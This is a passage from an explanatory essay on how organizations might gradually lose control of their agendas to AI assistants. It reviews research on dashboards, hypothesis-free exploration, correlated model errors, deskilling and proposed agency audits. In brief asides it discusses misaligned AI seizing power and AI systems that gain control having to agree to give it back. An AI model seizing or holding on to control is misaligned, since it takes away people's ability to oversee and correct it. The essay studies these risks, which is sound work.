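People could lose some of their power to set agendas because many organizations now rely on the same few language models to filter information. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025. A minister who distrusted one clerk could ask another, but if a widely used model tends to overlook a certain kind of problem, thousands of organizations could overlook it at once.

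Another answer follows from Kulveit and colleagues' theory. The clerk was a member of society himself, so if the minister's policies were ruining his home town, he had a reason to put that letter on top of the pile. The government also couldn't run without people like him.

Neither answer makes AI a complete break with the past. Accounting rules, school league tables and the measurement of land in acres also led people across whole countries to leave out the same things, and many clerks served their masters against their neighbours' interests.

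### Power for some people

A different objection is that the power people lose would go to other people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, argues that even if nobody earns a wage, some people will own the companies and the machines, and AI systems can invest the income for them. The leaders of powerful states and AI companies are few and want to keep their positions. If their AI systems are truthful, they will be warned when they are about to lose control. The likely result is extreme concentration of power among humans. The notes estimate that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI are about a tenth as likely as either such concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

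The evidence from organizations fits this objection well, because identifiable people had the power in each case. eBay designed its sellers' dashboard, an engineer wrote the instructions for sorting veterans' contracts, and vendors train their own models.

A branch head whose proposal never reaches the vote loses just as much whether her director or a piece of software left it out. But she can argue with a director, and residents can vote out a council, so it would be a mistake to blame "the AI" for a choice that a manager or vendor made.

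The people in charge could also find that they have kept their titles but lost the power that came with them. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, though he has no say in how the government spends the money. The comparison is imperfect because English kings lost much of their power through war and revolution rather than by quietly delegating it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also questions whether the theory describes a stable situation. If AI systems serve people well, delegating to them does little harm. If they are badly misaligned, the main danger is that they will seize power, which is a different threat. Gradual disempowerment is most clearly a separate problem if AI systems stay slightly misaligned for years, but by then people could have set millions of them to work on fixing the misalignment. However, this argument depends heavily on whom a system serves.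 An assistant could do exactly what a government department wants and still leave out what the public wants, and nobody in the department would see anything to fix.

### Time to change course

Some organizations ignore their tools, like the shop owners who never opened their dashboards, and others replace them, as Klarna did. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more broadly that a gradual loss of power would give people years to understand what was happening, with AI to help them, while a sudden takeover might leave no time to respond. On this view, researchers should concentrate on more urgent risks and leave this one for later.

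Boudreaux gives three reasons waiting might fail. AI systems that had gained control would have to agree to give it back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many decisions would be costly and complicated. The first reason applies only near the end of the process. The other two are familiar from ordinary organizations. For example, a library whose only outreach worker has retired already faces a small version of them.

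A slow problem gives people time to respond only if somebody is watching for it. A company would notice falling sales or angry customers, but not a question that nobody was asking. Competition could also stop an organization from acting on a problem it had noticed. A league can change the rules for 30 clubs at once, and a government can change them for the companies in its territory, but nobody has that authority over rival states.

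### When delegation gives better questions

Handing over part of the agenda could be an improvement. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. In the invented library, the assistant brought up the cancelled bus after the heads had stopped talking about the estate. Boudreaux says AI has increased his own agency, because he can now build apps and simulations he never thought he could make.

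Delegation could also let more people take part. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes how AI systems could help voters decide on ballot initiatives, which are proposals that citizens vote on directly. Printed voting guides often run to several dense pages per question, so few people could study hundreds of questions. With an AI proxy, they could vote on that many, and more often. But somebody would still write the questions, and a voter whose proxy answers 300 of them may never look at most. Voters would decide many more issues without necessarily gaining more say over which issues are put to a vote.

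80,000 Hours acknowledges that a society run by benevolent AI systems might look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose to hand over the future. But it worries that people could do so without meaning to, in a way few would endorse. To judge whether an AI system asks better questions than people do, someone needs questions from another source for comparison, and a branch head who joined the library after the assistant arrived may never have seen any.

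## What helps people keep choosing their own questions?

The usual advice is to choose a question before looking at the data. Marketing professors Stefano Puntoni and Bart De Langhe call this decision-driven analytics in *Leading With Decision-Driven Data Analytics* (MIT Sloan Management Review). They tell managers to "find data for a purpose" instead of finding a purpose for the data they already have.

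The main example is RollingBoulder, a pseudonym for a media company that sells subscriptions. It used its customer records to predict who was likely to cancel, and sent those people a thank-you gift with their renewal letter. But knowing who is likely to cancel doesn't show whether a gift will change anyone's mind, so the company had to test this by sending gifts to customers picked at random. The gift made the most loyal customers more likely to stay, but it made those most likely to cancel, the customers the company had been targeting, even more likely to leave.

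Puntoni and De Langhe want managers to list many possible actions, cut the list to a few, and only then work out with their analysts what data would help rank them. They see no benefit in collecting data that wouldn't change the decision.

Puntoni and De Langhe argue from cases like this one and don't compare teams that use the method with teams that don't. An excerpt from their book describes how easily numbers distract people. A shop sells water for $3, chips for $1 and gum for $2, and Joey buys a pack of chips. When people are asked how much he spent, one in four adds up all three prices. The puzzle shows that people use numbers because they are there, but it doesn't show that starting from the decision would stop them.

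The method can also lose a good option when managers cut the list. RollingBoulder might have kept more customers by publishing better articles, but Puntoni and De Langhe suggest that the customer relationship manager could drop that idea because editorial content isn't her job. A library could drop the book van in the same way if another department runs the vehicles. The method also depends on someone noticing that there is a decision to make, and the branch heads who had stopped talking about people who never visit weren't considering any decision about them.

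### A gorilla in the step counts

An experiment with students seems to support the opposite advice. In *A hypothesis is a liability*, Yanai and Lercher (2020) gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. They asked one group to test three specific hypotheses, such as whether men and women took different numbers of steps, and to say what else the data showed. They asked the other group only what it could conclude. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a waving gorilla.

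The odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for students without a hypothesis. If a quarter of the students with hypotheses had found it, that odds ratio would mean that about 62 per cent of the others did, making them about two and a half times as likely to find it, not 4.8 times. The result comes from only 33 students, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Still, it is a warning for anyone who runs meetings, because the students with hypotheses also had an open question at the end of their list and still found the gorilla less often. Putting "any other business" at the end of a library meeting may not help much either.

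Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that a gorilla is nothing like a scientific discovery, because everyone recognizes a gorilla, while a falling apple means little to someone without a theory. They also argue that no one can explore data without a hypothesis, because every tool contains assumptions about what matters. They compare tools to fishing nets, which catch some things and let others through. A dashboard of loans likewise shows some things and leaves out others, even when a branch head looks at it with no question in mind. Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply that open-minded exploration can accompany hypothesis testing as well as replace it.

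Both pieces of advice can be right at different stages of work. Yanai and Lercher call the exploratory stage "night science" and the testing stage "day science". Exploration produces many false leads. If an analyst checks 20 pairs of unrelated measures, each with a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by luck, she has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false pattern. She then needs a definite question and fresh data to test which patterns are real.

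The two methods also find different things. The students could find the gorilla by exploring because it was in their data, but exploring RollingBoulder's records would not have revealed the effect of its gift, which they didn't contain. A library could begin by mapping its loans and notice an empty patch where the housing estate is. It could then consider a book van for the estate, and try one to collect the data it needs to decide.

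### Who can change the screen

Managers can explore only if their software lets them. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Diffusion Of Digital Dashboards*, Reinking (2013) surveyed 391 American managers who used dashboards. Those who could adapt their dashboards more freely reported better decisions, and so did those whose measures matched their organization's strategy. However, Reinking concludes that dashboards with strategic measures work better when managers have less freedom to change them.

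The figures support a weaker conclusion. At an average match with strategy, one standard deviation more flexibility went with decisions that managers rated about 0.3 standard deviations better. When the match was one standard deviation closer than average, the benefit fell to less than 0.1 but stayed positive. This interaction was significant only by a lenient standard, which the other three that Reinking could test did not meet.

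His interviews with 27 managers explain why executives might still want a fixed screen. If people in each office choose their own measures, they may replace the company's priorities with ones that suit them, and conversations between offices become harder. One manager said, "You do not need flexibility; it actually causes more problems". Some executives were happy for junior staff to treat the measures as the goal, which other researchers call surrogation and regard as an error. These executives thought a clerk in Japan could process trades accurately without caring about a strategy written in New York.

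That works as long as the strategy is right. A fixed dashboard protects a priority from managers who would rather watch something else, but it also hides evidence that the priority is wrong. At one university in Reinking's study, staff pressed a vice-president to add housing occupancy to the dashboard. According to the person he interviewed, the new figures did much to persuade the university's leaders not to build two dormitories. This depended on someone being able to add a number that the leaders weren't already watching.

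Reinking's survey could easily have missed the harm done by a fixed screen, because managers rated their own decisions. A branch head who never hears about the estate has no reason to rate her decisions lower for ignoring it. The remedies for surrogation, such as using several measures, don't solve this problem if all the measures are based on the same mistaken strategy.

An organization could keep a few shared measures unchanged for a year, let each office add its own, and have someone who didn't choose the shared measures review them before they are renewed. This seems sensible, but none of these studies tested it.

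### Writing first, asking second

Writing down one's own view of a problem before asking an AI assistant for help is the equivalent of choosing the question first. Boudreaux told RAND that he does this because he worries he will tend to accept whatever the model gives him.

Some evidence supports him. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of arguments for a claim about health. Half could use a language model from the start, while the others had to write at least three ideas first. People who wrote first ended up with ideas that overlapped less with the model's and felt more in control. They also produced more ideas, 5.6 on average compared with 3.9, although that difference could be due to chance. However, each person's ideas were no more varied, and the researchers had chosen the claim.

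Reading order also matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary influenced people's opinions more when they saw it before other users' reviews than after them. The reviews had the same influence in either position. An official using a tool like Consult could therefore read a random sample of responses before looking at the suggested themes.

Writing first may not help much if the AI then rewrites the result. In an experiment reported in *Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2025), 486 people invented new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. In one group, people wrote a short idea and a model rewrote it. In another, people developed their own ideas with the help of analogies and questions from the model. Experts rated both groups' ideas above those of people who had no AI, and rated the rewritten ideas highest. But rewriting made people's ideas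 more alike, while the analogies and questions made them more varied. In a sample of 20 conversations from the rewriting group, 90 per cent of people simply accepted the model's version.

The questioning method took more mental effort, and people who used it didn't come up with more varied ideas than people who used an ordinary chatbot. So it may be best to save it for the few meetings where an organization sets its priorities.

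The experiment closest to problem framing is less encouraging. In *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing*, Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues (2025) gave 280 people with design experience problems to redefine. In a typical example of this skill, office workers complain about a slow lift that can't safely go faster, so a designer treats the boring wait as the problem and improves the waiting area. People who used AI didn't produce better definitions than people who worked alone, whether they chatted freely with it, asked it for finished answers or followed a structured process. Among the AI users, skilled designers came up with more original definitions and felt more in control than unskilled ones.

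A current model might suggest better definitions than GPT-4o, which Shin and colleagues used in August 2024, but it could still leave a gap between people who can judge a definition and people who can't. Training in how AI works doesn't seem to remove the risk of deferring to it. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial with 44 doctors, flawed AI advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the doctors were free to ignore it.

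### Keeping the rejected options

An assistant that cuts 20 proposals to three could also save the other 17, with a line on why it left each one out. No trial seems to have tested whether such a record changes what people choose. The closest evidence is *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), which compared AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people examine possible answers themselves. Performance was equal with both, so a manager who checked only accuracy would have missed that recommendations made people more inclined to say yes. Experts shifted as much as novices.

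Few people will read 17 rejected proposals every month, but a small sample could expose a lasting bias. Suppose the assistant rejects the book van every month and the branch heads read three of the 17 rejected proposals at random. They have only an 18 per cent chance of seeing the van in any month, but a 90 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in a year. They are much less likely to catch a good idea that somebody proposes only once.

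People can keep this record only if the proposals exist before the assistant sorts them. If the assistant writes the proposals itself, there may be no list of the ones it didn't produce.

### Asking several models

Asking a second AI system can reveal some of what the first one missed, but different models often give similar answers. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from different models had an average similarity score of 0.75, compared with 0.86 for repeated answers from one model. Answers by different people scored about 0.66, so most pairs of models were more alike than people were. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) had already found average similarities of 71 to 82 per cent between different models' answers to open-ended questions.

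Models also make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

If three forecasters make errors of equal size that average out to zero, averaging their forecasts reduces the expected squared error to (1 + 2*r*)/3 of its original size, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. That is a 53 per cent reduction when the correlation is 0.2, but only 15 per cent when it is 0.77.

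Better models may not help here. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found that more accurate ones had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. These studies concern wrong answers and similar wording rather than overlooked problems. If models also tend to overlook the same problems, the library would learn more from one resident of the estate than from a third model.

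### People who can work without the tool

An organization can question an assistant's view of a problem only if someone on the staff can form a different one. Evidence that people lose such skills comes mostly from medicine. Doctors who look for growths in the bowel can use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the examinations they did without AI.

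Spotting a growth is a form of noticing, so this evidence is closer to our subject than the tests on fractions that Chin and colleagues describe. But the patients or the season may also have changed between the two periods. Another review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, reports that doctors' skills neither improved nor declined in a prospective trial.

Neither study tested a way to prevent the loss. Regular practice without the tool is an obvious candidate, but its risk depends on the setting. A hospital that switches off a helpful detector so that its doctors can practise may miss growths in patients, while a library that runs one meeting a quarter without its assistant risks far less.

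### RAND's proposals in an ordinary office

Moon and Boudreaux recommend checks for whole organizations. They base these proposals on their model of group decisions, not on trials. In June 2026, Boudreaux said he and his colleagues were still developing what they call agency audits.

The recommendation closest to these audits is to evaluate how an AI system affects people's part in decisions, as well as its abilities and safety. Before buying an assistant, the library could give it last year's proposals and count how often its shortlist included the one the heads had chosen. Three proposals picked at random from 20 would include the chosen one 15 per cent of the time, so a useful assistant should do far better. The heads should also look at the proposals the assistant left out, because last year's choice may have been a poor one.

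Moon and Boudreaux also suggest minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes matters such as elections, military operations and critical infrastructure. At the library, for example, if four AI systems vote alongside the nine heads, the systems and three heads can outvote the other six. Requiring at least five heads to support any decision would prevent that. It would not prevent a shortlist from leaving out proposals, so the library would also need a rule such as letting any head put a proposal straight on the ballot. Competing companies may need an outside body to impose such rules on all of them, as the baseball league did for its clubs.

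They also want organizations to track, over several years, the part people play in decisions. An office could record who first raised each item on its agenda. If people raised 80 per cent of the items one year and 30 per cent five years later, managers would have reason to investigate. The fall wouldn't prove harm, because the assistant might be raising matters that people used to miss.

A reversibility test would measure whether people could take the work back. The library could switch off its assistant for a month and time how long staff take to sort the 900 comments and draft proposals. At two minutes a comment, reading alone would take 30 hours, or three weeks for a research team with 10 hours a week. The library might then decide to keep more staff, or to read only a sample of comments in an emergency.

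Staff could pass that test and still sort the comments into categories they had learned from the assistant. To check for this, each head could list the library's main problems before reading the assistant's monthly summary, then compare the two. If the heads' lists matched the summary more closely every year, they could ask some residents to write lists too.
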